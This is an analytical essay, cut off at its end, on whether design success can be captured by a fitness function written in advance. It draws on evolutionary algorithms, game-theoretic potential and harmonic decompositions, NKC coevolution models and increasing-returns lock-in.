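# Why no fitness function can be written in advance for complex technical and economic systems, and what follows for design by optimisation

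## The claim that a design's real test cannot be written as a formula

Design optimisation means choosing the details of a product or system by calculation, to maximise a stated measure of quality or minimise a stated cost. Engineers use it for antennas, aircraft parts and electric motors, among other things. It requires a rule that scores every candidate design. Engineers call this rule an objective function, or a cost function when lower scores are better. In evolutionary algorithms, which are search programs that borrow their vocabulary from biology, it is usually called a fitness function.

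A good score doesn't settle whether a design succeeds. A motor that does well in the calculation still has to find buyers, fit the machines that other firms make, run on the current the grid supplies, and meet the regulations in force when it goes on sale. In the mid-2000s Laurent Krähenbühl, an electrical engineer writing about design, argued that nobody can write in advance a function that gives a design's real success from its own characteristics. Designers would like such a function, which Krähenbühl called the "adaptation function" and described as a mirage. If he is right, every objective function an engineer writes is a substitute for one that no engineer has. How worrying that is depends on what kind of impossibility he meant, which he never quite specifies.

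### The problem an optimiser solves

A standard optimisation problem starts with parameters, the quantities a designer is free to vary. For an electric motor these might be the width of the air gap, the number of turns in the winding and the thickness of the magnets. A model then computes how a motor with those dimensions would behave: its torque, its losses, its temperature. The objective function condenses this behaviour into one number, perhaps the losses at normal speed. Constraints exclude designs that break some limit, such as a winding hotter than its insulation can stand. With x for the list of parameters and M(x) for the model's output, the task is to

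minimise f(x) = F(M(x)), subject to g₁(x) ≤ 0, g₂(x) ≤ 0, and so on,

where F is the scoring rule and each g is a constraint, written so that zero or less means "acceptable".

The search program usually treats the model as a black box, supplying parameters and receiving a number without using the physics in between. In electrical engineering, the box often contains a finite-element calculation, which divides the device into a mesh of small cells and solves the field equations cell by cell. If a dimension changes, the software has to draw a new mesh, which shifts the answer slightly for reasons unrelated to the device. Krähenbühl points out that this numerical noise gives the cost function many small false dips. A method that follows the local slope downhill easily stops in one of them, while one that spreads many candidates over the whole range of designs mostly escapes, provided the noise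 is fine-grained and small compared with the real variation.

Evolutionary algorithms spread candidates in this way. Eiben and Smith's *From Evolutionary Computation to the Evolution of Things* gives an example in which the candidates are formulas meant to fit a set of data. The program begins with 100 formulas and scores each one by the inverse of its total prediction error. It draws 50 parents, with each formula's chance of being drawn proportional to its score (selection), and pairs them at random. Each pair produces two offspring by exchanging randomly chosen pieces (crossover), and the program then replaces a random piece of each offspring with a new one (mutation). The 50 parents and 50 offspring make up the next generation, and the cycle repeats. Scores tend to rise over the generations as long as similar candidates have similar scores.

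Eiben and Smith note that the only parts of this machinery that depend on the problem are the fitness function and the translation of the stored code into an actual candidate. Selection uses only the scores, so a fault that would matter in the outside world can affect the search only if the score or the constraints reflect it.

Optimisation works very well where people can state what they need. An evolutionary algorithm designed an antenna for NASA's ST5 spacecraft. The antenna was one of many odd shapes that expert designers would have been unlikely to draw, and the same method could rework the designs quickly when the requirements changed. This was an easy case because the antenna had a specification and faced no rivals or customers after launch. Art is at the opposite extreme. *Evolution & Foundation* (2026), a paper about evolving artworks with AI as a partner, describes finding fitness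 criteria that a program can measure automatically as a challenge the field has always had. Decades of attempts to break beauty down into computable measures have had limited success. Most products fall somewhere between the antenna and the artwork.

### Breeders and ecosystems

Words like "population" and "fitness" lead people to compare optimisation with nature, treating the candidates as a species and the cost function as its ecosystem. Krähenbühl thinks this comparison is misplaced, because an ecosystem has no aim and a species does not change in order to survive. Its members differ, and the species changes because only some of them survive. He calls it animism to say that bacteria adapt *so as to* resist antibiotics.

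He prefers to compare the optimising engineer to a horse breeder, who chooses the parents to produce a powerful animal for the farm, a fast one for the racecourse or a small, docile one for riding. The breeder knows what counts as a good foal before it is born. Breeders were good at this long before anyone understood heredity, much as an engineer can get good results from an evolutionary algorithm without understanding how part of it works.

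*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) draws the same distinction, again with horse breeders on one side, and shows that it also applies to computer programs. In most engineering work, a researcher writes a fitness function, such as the distance a legged robot walks before it falls over. Some programs have no such function. In these, digital organisms, pieces of code that copy themselves, compete for processor time or storage space, and the ones that manage to reproduce remain. This is implicit selection, or selection by survival within an environment. A programmer writes the rules of that environment but never specifies what a good organism is. Krähenbühl takes his evidence from artificial-life simulations, the tradition to which such programs belong.

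Natural and algorithmic fitness also differ in timing. Eiben and Smith describe natural fitness as an effect of selection and reproduction, which an observer works out afterwards. In an algorithm, the fitness value comes first and causes the selection. Using the same word for both is probably why people so easily move from the fact that evolution produced a good solution to the idea that a definition of "good" existed beforehand.

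Writing about simulations of economies, Chattoe (1998), in *Just How (Un)realistic are Evolutionary Algorithms as Representations of Social Processes?*, had already objected to treating algorithms that use a fitness function as descriptions of how firms and markets change. He argued that a fitness function gives the whole system a purpose from outside and assumes global knowledge, because it allows a comparison of every individual with every other. He likened a programmer who uses one to a cattle breeder who measures success by the extra meat on a new strain of cow. Chattoe accepts this approach when the aim is to find the best value of a fixed function, since that job requires a designed score.

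### Krähenbühl's argument

Krähenbühl's text is an essay, with no proof and no experiment of his own. He writes that he wants to open up the subject by provoking reactions from people who practise optimisation. He argues mainly, and optimistically, that technologies, organisations and ideas all evolve by mechanisms for which genetics is a good model. He concedes in passing that the adaptation function is missing, and spends only a few paragraphs on it. Most of the support for this point is in the earlier examples.

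His best example is the car. He asks why nobody sold today's car a century ago instead of the pretty, slightly ridiculous 1898 model with its big spoked wheels. He thinks the missing technology is only part of the answer. If a modern design office, with its computers and a hundred years of experience, had to design a vehicle for people to build and use in 1905, he expects it would have great trouble improving on the cars that succeeded at the time. The Renault Twingo, a small modern city car, would not have "survived" in 1905 for more than a few hours and a few kilometres. Customers, roads, repair shops, materials, tyres, fuels and lubricants have all changed along with the car. On this view, a good part of what people call progress is the adaptation of devices to changing surroundings.

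The few hours and few kilometres are rhetorical, since nobody has run the test. But the dependence is real, and he shows it across places as well as across time. Compared with a car for France, a car for central Africa has to suit different incomes, roads, supplies of spare parts and garage skills, as well as fuel of less regular composition.

He also gives an example that is more relevant to engineers because the calculation was correct. The École Centrale de Lyon, an engineering school, got new buildings in 1969, four years before the first oil shock. An architect who had proposed a more expensive building to save on heating would have lost the contract. At the prices people then assumed, the extra insulation could not be justified, even over the very long term. The architects of that period had built well for an environment that later disappeared, though after 1973 it became easy to accuse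 them of carelessness.

Even when established companies study their products equally carefully before launch, some catch on and others don't. The Renault 5, launched in 1972, caught on, but buyers found the Renault 14 less suitable in use and it soon disappeared. No judge or central authority decided either outcome. Krähenbühl concludes that adaptation cannot be measured in advance, only afterwards, by observing what survived.

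He describes the environment that does this sorting by analogy with physics, his own discipline. An electromagnetic field determines the force on a particle at a given place. The field combines the effects of many other particles acting from a distance, and it can change independently of the particle under study or because of that particle's presence. Different features of the field matter for different particles, depending on whether they carry a charge and whether they are moving. Similarly, he suggests, a device meets a single pressure to be this way or that, which comes from an almost infinite set of other devices and living things, some of them intelligent. Ideally, the designer would have this "adaptation field" as an explicit function of the device's characteristics, including the number of copies the firm hopes to sell, which would make design a standard optimisation problem again.

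Set out in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. A device succeeds or fails through its interactions with an almost endless set of other things, including other devices, buyers, infrastructure, prices and rules.
2. These surroundings differ from place to place and change over time, partly on their own and partly in reaction to the device.
3. No authority scores devices before they go into use, so people can measure success only afterwards, from what survives and what disappears.
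4. To extract one device's adaptation function in advance, a designer would need laws for the behaviour of the system around it.
5. In artificial-life simulations the rules are known, simple and few, and researchers still generally fail to establish such laws.
6. The rules of a real technical and economic system are more numerous, less simple and only partly known.
7. It is therefore illusory for a designer to aim at an explicit adaptation function.

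Krähenbühl leaves the reader to supply the sixth line, and few readers will object to it. He reasons from an easy case to a hard one. If people can't find laws of behaviour for a toy world, they won't find them for the car market. This is a respectable way to argue, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the one he draws. He writes that researchers *generally* fail to find such laws, and then that the goal is *totally* illusory. But researchers evidently do find laws for some toy worlds, and the real system in question might resemble one of those.

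The requirement for laws of the surrounding system is also strict. A baker can know that a cheaper loaf will sell faster tomorrow without knowing any law of the economy. Such knowledge covers only a small change in one place for a short time, but plenty of engineering consists of small changes.

### Four things "cannot" might mean

Let S be a design's success, x the design and e the environment, meaning the state of everything else that decides whether the design survives. The adaptation function would be a formula A such that S = A(x). Someone who says that engineers cannot write A in advance could mean any of these:

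- There is no such function.
- There is a function, but it depends on more than the design: S = A(x, e).
- The function has variables that nobody can name before they arise. Such variables are *unprestatable*, which is worse than being hard to predict, since a forecaster at least knows what to forecast.
- The function exists, but nobody can know it or compute it.

The practical consequences depend on which version of the claim is true. If success also depends on the environment, the designer has to describe the environment as well as the product, which is laborious but normal. If the function exists but can't be found, the designer can try to estimate it and accept some error. Unprestatable variables spoil that estimate because past data don't include them. If no function exists, the designer should stop trying to estimate one, because there is nothing to estimate.

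Krähenbühl's examples of the car in 1905, the car in central Africa and the school in Lyon all support dependence on the environment. They support little else. A historian of engineering could explain in some detail why a Twingo would fail in 1905, and could do it without building one, so the function for 1905 looks fairly knowable to someone who knows 1905. What the architects of 1969 lacked was the future value of e. They could perfectly well have named the price of heating oil as a variable. (The ecological cost of heating is a more awkward case. Krähenbühl says that people then very generally ignored it, and a criterion everybody ignores is some way towards being one that nobody can name.)

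The comparison with the field also supports the claim that fitness depends on the environment, and it is more hopeful than he suggests. Physicists invented fields to simplify calculations. Once they know the field at a point, they can ignore the countless particles that produce it. This fails when the particle under study is strong enough to move those particles, which is why textbooks specify a small "test charge". A product that is small relative to its market might be treated the same way, but one that sells hundreds of millions of units can't be, because it changes the market.

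That success shows only afterwards is the premise people find most persuasive, and I think it is easy to over-read.

A quantity that is measured after the event may still be calculable beforehand. Breaking a particular rope is a sure way to learn its breaking load, yet the manufacturer prints a good estimate on the label. The premise shows that someone who has only the record of past survivors, and no theory connecting survival to anything measurable, cannot write the function, but it doesn't show that no function exists.

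The artificial-life evidence also suggests that the function exists but is out of reach. In a simulation with fixed rules, a function from starting conditions to outcomes certainly exists, because the program is one, but researchers lack a shorter one. Lehman and colleagues recall a standard result of computer science that, for many programs, nobody can predict the outcome without running them.

Krähenbühl gives one example that suggests some variables cannot be stated in advance. He says that nobody analysing the telecommunications market in 1990, in whatever detail, could have imagined the market fifteen years later, with one telephone for every inhabitant aged eight or over. But he doesn't distinguish between forecasting a known quantity badly and leaving the right quantity off the list. The number of telephones is a known quantity, so his example is weaker evidence for such variables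 than it could be.

None of his premises supports the remaining claim, that there is no function. Despite the word "mirage", he doesn't seem to believe it either. He writes that designers have no *access* to the adaptation function. He supposes that a usable cost function has its minimum in roughly the same place, and he assumes a single underlying adaptation function even when he discusses designs with several criteria. His considered position is that success depends on the environment and that designers cannot access the resulting function.

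### The function that arrives too late

The argument also should not rest on the claim that no function exists, because some function always does. In *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*, Kloumann and Tygert (2020) argue that no single number can capture fairness in algorithms that make decisions affecting people. In a footnote, they dismiss the obvious objection that any history can be described as maximising some function, such as one that equals 1 for what actually happens and 0 for every other possibility.

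For cars, that function would give 1 to the models that lasted and 0 to the rest. It would match the sales record perfectly, but an engineer couldn't use it, because nobody knows its value until after the launch, when the decision has already been made. It also gives 0 to every car that nobody built, however good. Because it has no intermediate values, a search program would have no slope to follow even if it had the function. Kloumann and Tygert say that such a function is not "optimizable" in any useful sense. They find the same circularity in "survival of the fittest" when "fittest" means whatever survives, because survival specifies the values being optimised only after the fact.

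They also concede that a single score may be enough for a simple problem, such as a robot vacuum cleaner. But they reject the idea that a score exists, in any helpful sense, merely because something won.

Chattoe mentions in passing how biologists can avoid this circularity. They can measure some skill independently, such as the rate at which an animal finds food, and then check whether animals that are better at it leave more offspring. This is hard to do outside a laboratory, but the claim is empirical because the answer could be no. The equivalent for cars would use fuel consumption, price or the frequency of repairs. An adaptation function is worth arguing over only if someone can measure its inputs before the launch and the launch could refute its predictions.

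### Whether evolutionary algorithms describe societies at all

Krähenbühl's argument requires technical change to work like a genetic algorithm yet lack the fitness function that a genetic algorithm depends on. In this comparison, firms start from the best existing products, combine their good points (sometimes with unexpected new faults), and occasionally add a new idea or make a mistake. Chattoe's paper is about whether anyone can keep the comparison without the fitness function.

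Chattoe criticises a group of economic models by Arifovic and others in which strings of code represent firms' pricing decisions and change through selection, crossover and mutation. As a description of business, this means that firms copy one another in proportion to success. To do so, they would have to know what their rivals intend and how well each rival's strategy is working. Chattoe finds it even less plausible that they would know how well the strategies are working than that they would know their rivals' intentions. The models' fitness function therefore depends on information that real firms are unlikely to have.

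He thinks a 1994 simulation by Dosi and colleagues does better. Each firm has a collection of pricing rules and keeps a running total of the profit each has earned. It tends to use the rules that have earned more, but gives untried rules a minimum chance of being used. It drops any rule that loses money or sets a price outside a broad sensible range. Nobody ranks the rules beforehand, since such models usually assume that people can do this only in trivial environments. The firm can still make some judgements early, because it can reject an absurd price without trying it. It discovers that a price is unprofitable only by trying it.

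Cars may suit the evolutionary picture better than pricing rules do. A manufacturer can look up a rival's sales, buy the car and take it apart, so it can copy what works without knowing what the rival was thinking. But it still has to work out which features made the car sell.

Other researchers are less worried. Vié, Kleinnijenhuis and Farmer (2021), in *Qualities, challenges and future of genetic algorithms*, call these algorithms an adequate tool for modelling evolving systems "from games to economies". But they also observe that fitness criteria are implicit in nature and explicit in most genetic algorithms, the difference that worried Chattoe. Researchers, including Chattoe, continued this work despite his doubts. In *Evolutionary Mechanisms*, Chattoe and Edmonds report that there are now many simulations of social phenomena with components analogous to biological evolution. Even in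 1998, Chattoe thought a coherent evolutionary account of social change was possible, and he noted that most descriptive models work without a global fitness function.

Chattoe could not settle how much purpose there is in an institution like a market. Markets do not force firms to maximise profit, but a competitive market does seem to require them to cover their costs, at least in the long run, and an engineer can write that test down today. If covering costs made up most of the real test, Krähenbühl's mirage would be much more real than he supposed. Chattoe thought the answer had to come from evidence, not ideology. It is hard to get partly because whether a car covers its costs depends on which other cars are for sale.

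## Designs whose success depends on other designs

Rival cars are a harder part of a car's environment to deal with than the climate or the state of the roads, because the firms that sell them take the competition into account when choosing their designs. Let y stand for the rivals' choices, and u(x, y) for the success of design x given those choices. The adaptation function in Krähenbühl's *Les représentations génétiques d'objets* depends on x alone. In some kinds of competition no such function exists, which can be proved with an example of three delivery vans.

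Suppose a third of buyers care only about price, a third only about range and a third only about load space. The vans compare like this:

| Van | Price | Range | Load space |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | best | second | worst |
| B | worst | best | second |
| C | second | worst | best |

When only vans A and B are on offer, B wins on range and load space and takes two thirds of the customers. In the same way, C beats B, and A beats C. A score s that ranked the vans would need s(B) > s(A), s(C) > s(B) and s(A) > s(C), so s(A) would have to be greater than itself, which is impossible however much data we collect.

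Scoring each van by its average result against the vans on the market, counting 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, gives a ranking, but the ranking depends on market shares. If A makes up 60% of the market and B and C 20% each, B averages 0.4, A 0 and C −0.4. If C has the 60% instead, A averages 0.4, C 0 and B −0.4. B goes from best to worst without any change to its design.

Biologists call this frequency dependence. Ispolatov and Doebeli (2013), in *Chaos and Unpredictability in Evolution*, describe it as selection in which the current make-up of a population determines whether a trait is an advantage. Their example is a preference for a particular food, whose value depends on what everyone else eats. Krähenbühl finds it hard to say how well a species fits its ecosystem without saying how many members it has. He mentions small city cars around Paris, where a fairly stable number of buyers each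 year choose among the models on sale. His adaptation function includes the number of copies the firm plans to make, but not the numbers made by other firms.

### One function for everybody

Even where no function of x alone exists, there may be a single function of everybody's choices together that rises whenever any firm improves its own position. Game theorists call this a potential function. Here a "game" is just a list of agents, the choices open to each, and the payoff each receives for every combination of choices. A function φ is a potential for the game if

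φ(x′, y) − φ(x, y) = u(x′, y) − u(x, y)

for every agent, every pair of choices x and x′ open to that agent, and every combination y of the others' choices, where u is that agent's own payoff. The same φ has to work for all of them.

We can test whether a potential φ exists by letting agents change their choices one at a time until all have returned to their original choices, and adding up the mover's gain at each step. If φ exists, each gain is the change in φ, which ends at its original value, so the total is zero. Conversely, if the total is zero for every such cycle, φ exists.

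A printer maker and a firm that sells cheap ink cartridges each choose between two technical standards for the cartridge socket. The cartridge firm wants to match the printer maker's choice, while the printer maker wants to differ. Each firm receives 1 if it gets its way and −1 if it doesn't. In a second example, two radio operators each choose between two bands. An operator alone on a band receives 0, and operators that share a band receive −1 each. In both examples, both participants start on option 1.

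| Who moves | Choices afterwards | Mover's gain, standards | Mover's gain, radio bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printer maker / operator 2 | 1 and 2 | +2 | +1 |
| Cartridge firm / operator 1 | 2 and 2 | +2 | −1 |
| Printer maker / operator 2 | 2 and 1 | +2 | +1 |
| Cartridge firm / operator 1 | 1 and 1 | +2 | −1 |
| Total | | 8 | 0 |

In the standards contest, each move benefits the firm that makes it, but four moves return the firms to where they started. No function can therefore rise with every move, because it would have to return to its starting value after rising four times. The radio operators do have such a function, a potential that equals −1 when they share a band and 0 when they don't.

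An engineer still can't tell from the potential which band is better, because the better band is whichever one the other operator isn't using. But the potential does show where the operators can stop switching. Once they are on different bands, neither can gain by moving alone, which game theorists call a pure Nash equilibrium. From then on y is constant, and each operator has an ordinary function of x to work with.

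A high potential doesn't imply a good outcome either. Suppose two shops earn 3 each if both charge high prices and 2 each if both charge low prices. If only one charges low prices, it earns 4 and the other earns 1. Each shop gains 1 by cutting its price whatever the other does, so the number of shops that have cut their prices is a potential. When both cut their prices, the potential rises from 0 to 2, but each shop's profit falls from 3 to 2.

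### The part that circulates

Most games mix potential and chase. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) proves that any game with finitely many agents and choices splits in exactly one way into three parts. The paper represents a game as a graph, with a point for every combination of choices and a line between any two combinations that differ in one agent's choice. Each line is labelled with what that agent would gain by the change. These numbers form a flow, like currents in a network of pipes.

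The nonstrategic part of an agent's payoff depends only on the others' choices, so it doesn't appear on the graph. In the price war, a shop loses 2 when its rival cuts prices, whether or not it has cut its own. That loss explains why both shops end up worse off, but it gives neither a reason to act differently. The rest of the game divides into a potential part and a harmonic part. The potential part has the flow closest to the original that adds up to zero around every cycle. The harmonic part has the remaining flow, which circulates.

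The vans show what the split means for a designer. Suppose C's victory over B is worth 6, the other two victories are worth 3, and the loser always loses what the winner gains. Candogan and colleagues work out formulas for a rock-paper-scissors game with unequal prizes, and for these numbers the formulas give:

- a score for the firm's own van: 1 for C, 0 for A and −1 for B (the potential part);
- an adjustment for the rival's van: 1 against B, 0 against A and −1 against C (the nonstrategic part);
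- 4 for the winner and −4 for the loser (the harmonic part).

C against B comes to 1 + 1 + 4 = 6, as it should, and A against C comes to 0 − 1 + 4 = 3. An engineer who knew the prizes could write down the score for the firm's own van in advance, and that score accounts for part of each result. It ranks C highest, but A still beats C because the circulating part, 4, is larger than C's lead of 1 in the score. With equal prizes, the score for the firm's own van disappears.

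Potential games always have a pure Nash equilibrium, and agents who take turns choosing their best reply eventually reach one. Purely harmonic games, apart from special cases, have no pure equilibrium. They do have an equilibrium in which every agent chooses among its options at random with equal probability, but this is little help to a designer who has to choose one design.

This matters for Krähenbühl's comparison of a device's environment to an electromagnetic field. A charge that travels round a closed loop among stationary charges ends with no net gain in energy, so physicists can assign a potential to every point. A changing magnetic field creates an electric field that runs in loops, and a charge that goes round one gains energy, which is how a transformer works. That electric field has no such potential. The designer in the essay can treat the field as something to minimise only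 if it has a potential, and the essay does not address whether it does.

The link to games is mathematical. *A Geometric Decomposition of Finite Games* (Legacci, Mertikopoulos and Pradelski, 2024) starts from Helmholtz's theorem, by which a smooth field F that fades quickly enough with distance can be written as F = ∇φ + B, where ∇φ is the slope of a potential and B has no sources or sinks. The paper then studies agents who learn from experience, each choosing an option with a probability that grows exponentially with the total payoff that option would have earned so far. Their behaviour converges in potential games, but in harmonic games, if they adjust continuously, almost every path of play repeatedly returns as close as one likes to its starting point. So firms can keep learning from results without their choices ever settling.

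### What a missing potential leaves standing

A firm in a chase still has an explicit payoff function. The cartridge maker's payoff is 1 when the sockets match and −1 when they don't. The function has two inputs, and the printer maker controls one of them. If the cartridge maker knows the socket, its design problem is trivial.

A harmonic part also does not guarantee that players will keep cycling through the same choices. *Priority Coordination Games* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) studies vehicles that meet at a junction with no signals. Each vehicle announces a priority level, the vehicles cross in descending order of level, and a fixed rule settles ties. All of them want to cross early. The smallest case has two vehicles and two levels, and vehicle 0 goes first in a tie. Both vehicles start on the low level. Vehicle 1 raises its level and gains one place. Vehicle 0 then raises its own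 and gains the place back. Vehicle 1 can now return to the low level without losing a place, since it crosses second anyway, and then vehicle 0 can do the same, since it crosses first anyway. The gains round this cycle add up to 2, so the game has no potential.

Yet a vehicle never strictly gains by lowering its level. If vehicles move only when they strictly gain, N vehicles with L levels must therefore stop after at most N(L − 1) moves, or 16 moves for eight vehicles with three levels. The cycle can repeat only if vehicles also make moves that gain them nothing.

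At a junction where eight vehicles' paths cross at 16 points, Lin and colleagues calculate that the harmonic part makes up exactly one fifth of the incentives, measured by the squares of the gains, so even the best possible common objective misses that much. A planner can ignore that fifth if they only need to know which moves would benefit each vehicle, but not if they rely on the size of the gains. Lin and colleagues also show that an arbitrarily small charge on high priority levels removes every pure equilibrium while leaving the harmonic part unchanged. Predicting whether a market will settle therefore requires working through the actual moves, because the size of the harmonic part isn't enough to tell.

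### Landscapes that move

So far each agent has had two or three options. Real designs have many features, which interact with one another and with rivals' features. Biologists have simulated this kind of coevolution, in which each party adapts to others that are also adapting. They usually represent it with a fitness landscape, where similar designs lie close together and more successful designs stand higher. Kauffman and Johnsen (1991), in *Coevolution to the Edge of Chaos*, joined several landscapes so that a change in one species alters the landscapes of the others. For example, if frogs develop sticky tongues, slippery feet become more useful to flies.

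Each species in the NKC model has N traits that are either on or off. A trait's contribution to fitness depends on its own state, on K other traits of the same species and on C traits of each partner species. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1 for every combination of these traits' states, and a species' fitness is the average over its traits. K therefore sets how much a design's traits depend on each other, and C sets how much they depend on other designs. Without partners, the landscape has one peak when K = 0, and a climber can reach it from anywhere. When K is at its maximum, there are about 2ᴺ/(N + 1) peaks, or some 670,000 for 24 traits.

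The species take turns trying one random change, and each keeps its change if its own fitness rises. In one run, with eight species, 24 traits each and C = 1, average fitness climbed for a few hundred generations. Long quiet periods followed, interrupted by bursts of change that a single species had set off. All change stopped for good at about generation 1,600, when no species could improve its fitness with a single change while the others stayed the same. (K for this run is 17 in the text but 13 in the caption.)

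Kauffman and Johnsen then ran 100 pairs of species for each of several settings and found a rough dividing line at K = C. Pairs settled quickly when K was larger than C, but took a very long time to settle when K was smaller. If each species always made the best available change instead of a random improvement, pairs with K below C often fell into repeating cycles. Species with strong links to their partners were less fit before the pair settled than afterward.

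A search can settle quickly on a poor design. On a rugged landscape, a search that only moves uphill stops early because a peak is always close by, and those peaks tend to be lower. The simulated species with simpler internal structures reached higher fitness if they reached equilibrium at all.

Later work supports the dividing line, with some qualifications. *On Sexual Selection* (2021) reran the two-species model for 20,000 generations and found that, with 20 traits, fitness fell significantly once C was at least as large as K. *Introduction to the statistical theory of Darwinian evolution* explains how a group of species can fail to settle. When one species adapts, it disturbs some of its partners. If this causes, on average, more than one further species to adapt, the disturbance spreads as a chain reaction and the whole system keeps changing. That calculation assumes completely rugged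 landscapes, so its exact threshold shouldn't be applied elsewhere.

*Mass Extinctions vs. Uniformitarianism in Biological Evolution* cites proofs from 1992 that NKC models do not organise themselves to the edge of settling, where Kauffman and Johnsen found sustained fitness to be highest. Kauffman and Johnsen had suggested that selection might tune K and C until a system reached that edge. Without such tuning, designers have less reason to expect a mature market to become reasonably calm by itself.

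Management researchers have also used the model. *Avoiding Complexity Catastrophe in Coevolutionary Pockets* applies it to firms and their value chains, and defines competitive advantage as a firm's fitness at equilibrium. *Adaptation and Coevolution on an Emergent Global Competitive Landscape* (2007) stresses that instability lasts longer when there are more opponents, and repeats the management scholar McKelvey's advice to keep a firm's internal and external interdependencies "just below that of opponents". To follow this advice, a firm would have to count its own interdependencies and its rivals', and the paper says most firms are unlikely to start using the model soon. The model's larger weakness is its random tables. They are a fair way to study what happens in a typical set of interdependent designs, but engineers work hard to make their products untypical by agreeing on standards for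 plugs, voltages and screw threads. A good standard lowers C in the model, because a change on one side of an interface then doesn't disturb the other.

### Adaptation without a destination

One might still hope that a constant outside world would eventually pin the designs down. Ispolatov and Doebeli tested this hope on a single species with d continuous traits, competing only with its own kind. Let Q(x) be the number of individuals the surroundings can support if all of them have traits x, and let α(x, y) measure how strongly an individual with traits y competes with one that has traits x. A rare newcomer x in a population of y then grows at the rate

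f(x, y) = 1 − α(x, y) Q(y) / Q(x).

If this is positive the newcomer spreads, and the population takes a small step in its direction. Repeating the step gives a path through the space of possible designs. After some simplification, the path obeys

dxᵢ/dt = Σ bᵢⱼ xⱼ + Σ aᵢⱼₖ xⱼ xₖ − xᵢ³,

where the b and a coefficients describe how traits combine in competition, and the last term comes from Q and pulls every trait back towards zero.

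They drew the coefficients at random, made 50 such systems for each number of traits, and followed most of them from four random starting points. They counted a path as chaotic if tiny differences at the start grew exponentially. Chaos became noticeable at about 15 traits and was the most common outcome from about 35. Above 75, almost every path was chaotic. Without interactions between traits, the population always stopped changing.

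Q is the nearest thing in this model to an adaptation function. It depends only on the design, never changes, and has a single peak at zero, so an engineer who maximised it would choose zero for every trait. The chaotic populations were often near zero, but they were also often well to either side of it, and in the long run they moved through the whole region open to them. Ispolatov and Doebeli conclude that the state of such a population can never be the result of optimisation, even though every step is an adaptation and the external environment is constant.

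It is uncertain how far this result applies to technology. It depends on traits that interact, and although a car has more than 75 traits, the colour of the seats has little to do with the gearbox. Even for living things, the two biologists say there is little direct data on how many traits combine in this way. A follow-up, *Diversity and coevolutionary dynamics in high-dimensional phenotype spaces* (2017), found that in models with few traits, communities with little diversity usually settled, moderately diverse ones often didn't, and very diverse ones did. A crowded market might therefore be easier to design for than a half-filled one.

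In the 2013 paper, usually only a small fraction of the directions in which a population can move are unstable. Two histories may therefore look alike in any particular trait for a long time before they separate, so the instability may matter less to a short project.

### Freezing the others

A practical engineer might reply that rivals don't redesign their products constantly. If they change slowly, the engineer can treat y as a constant, optimise u(x, y) as an ordinary function of x, and repeat the optimisation when y changes.

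Biologists also treat the environment as fixed when they call a trait optimal. Jelasity (1999), in *The Adaptationist Stance and Evolutionary Computation*, lists this "frozen environment" among the assumptions they need, because an optimum makes sense only against fixed surroundings. He acknowledges that the analysis must then leave out how a population and its environment act on each other. For a single animal, the assumption is even contradictory, since the rest of its species is part of its environment and is evolving too. He still thinks the assumption can be a fairly good approximation over short periods, and compares it to solving a differential equation in small steps. He adds that most applications of evolutionary algorithms have a constant environment outside the population anyway.

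A simple case shows how short the period has to be. Suppose success falls with the square of the distance from an ideal that follows the rivals, u(x, y) = −(x − ky)², where k measures how closely the ideal follows them. A firm that designs perfectly for today's y, but goes on sale after y has moved by δ, loses k²δ². If rivals drift at a steady pace, halving the development time halves δ and cuts the loss to a quarter. The firm can optimise this way without a potential. Even the cartridge maker can do so between changes of socket, provided the printer maker takes longer to change the socket than the cartridge maker takes to copy it. But the firm can't treat a series of these optima, each found with rivals held fixed, as progress towards a best design. Holding rivals fixed also assumes that the firm's product is too small to affect theirs.

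Krähenbühl accepts freezing as a normal part of design work. His best example is the optimisation of a complete system, such as an electric drive, that engineers have divided into functional blocks with few and well-understood links between them. They optimise one block while treating all the others as already optimal, then move to the next, and repeat the cycle. He reports that the whole system usually converges after a few rounds, as the engineers hope. He calls such a system a small artificial ecosystem and suggests using it to study coevolution.

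When all the blocks share one total cost, the process converges because each step lowers that cost or leaves it unchanged, and the cost can't fall for ever. In game theory, the total cost with its sign reversed is called a potential. The speed of convergence depends on the links between blocks. For two blocks with settings x and y and a total cost of x² + y² + 2cxy, where c lies between −1 and 1, the best x for a given y is −cy, and the best y for a given x is −cx. Each full round therefore multiplies the remaining error by c². With c = 0.3, one round removes 91% of the error, while with c = 0.9 it takes 11 rounds to remove 90%. The few rounds he reports are what one would expect from blocks with few links.

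Block-by-block optimisation can also converge on an inferior design. For example, a motor and its controller might both run at 12 volts when both would be better at 48. Changing either one alone produces a drive that doesn't work, so the procedure leaves them at 12 volts unless someone changes both at once.

The guarantee no longer holds if the blocks have separate objectives. If the best x is py and the best y is qx, each round multiplies the error by pq. The process converges when pq is between −1 and 1, so two teams that want different things can still settle if the links between their choices are weak enough. When p = 1 and q = −1, the first team always wants to match the second, the second always wants the opposite of the first, and they cycle for ever, like the cartridge firm and the printer maker.

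A chief engineer can prevent this by giving both teams the same total cost, but competitors share no chief engineer. Krähenbühl mentions minehunting equipment as one case of coevolution, since it grows more effective as mines grow more sophisticated. Either side can treat the other's latest model as fixed and optimise against it, but the result will be good only until the other side does the same.

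## Designs that change the conditions they are judged under

A design can change the conditions it is judged under even when no rival reacts to it. Krähenbühl gives the example of central Africa in the mid-2000s, where filling stations sold almost no unleaded petrol. The cars on the road were on average twenty years older than those in western Europe and couldn't use it. New cars for the region therefore had to differ from European ones so that they could run on leaded petrol, and this kept up the demand for it.

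Designs also change the conditions they are judged under in other ways. A product that sells well gets cheaper, because its makers gain experience. Typists learn the keyboard that offices already own, so offices keep buying it. Competitors copy a successful product, which soon has to compete with the copies.

Let R(x) be the environment that results from releasing design x. Success, which so far has been A(x, e), becomes A(x, R(x)), which depends only on x. A designer who knew R would therefore have an adaptation function. But the designer may not know R, and the environment may also depend on accidents unrelated to the design.

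### A lead of three

Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, showed how much such accidents can matter. In his model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete machine. Buyers arrive one at a time, as their old machines wear out, and each must choose A or B at once and keep it. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Each technology becomes more valuable as more people use it, which economists call increasing returns to adoption. With n_A and n_B for the number of users so far, suppose the payoffs are:

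| Buyer | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers A | 10 + n_A | 8 + n_B |
| Prefers B | 8 + n_A | 10 + n_B |

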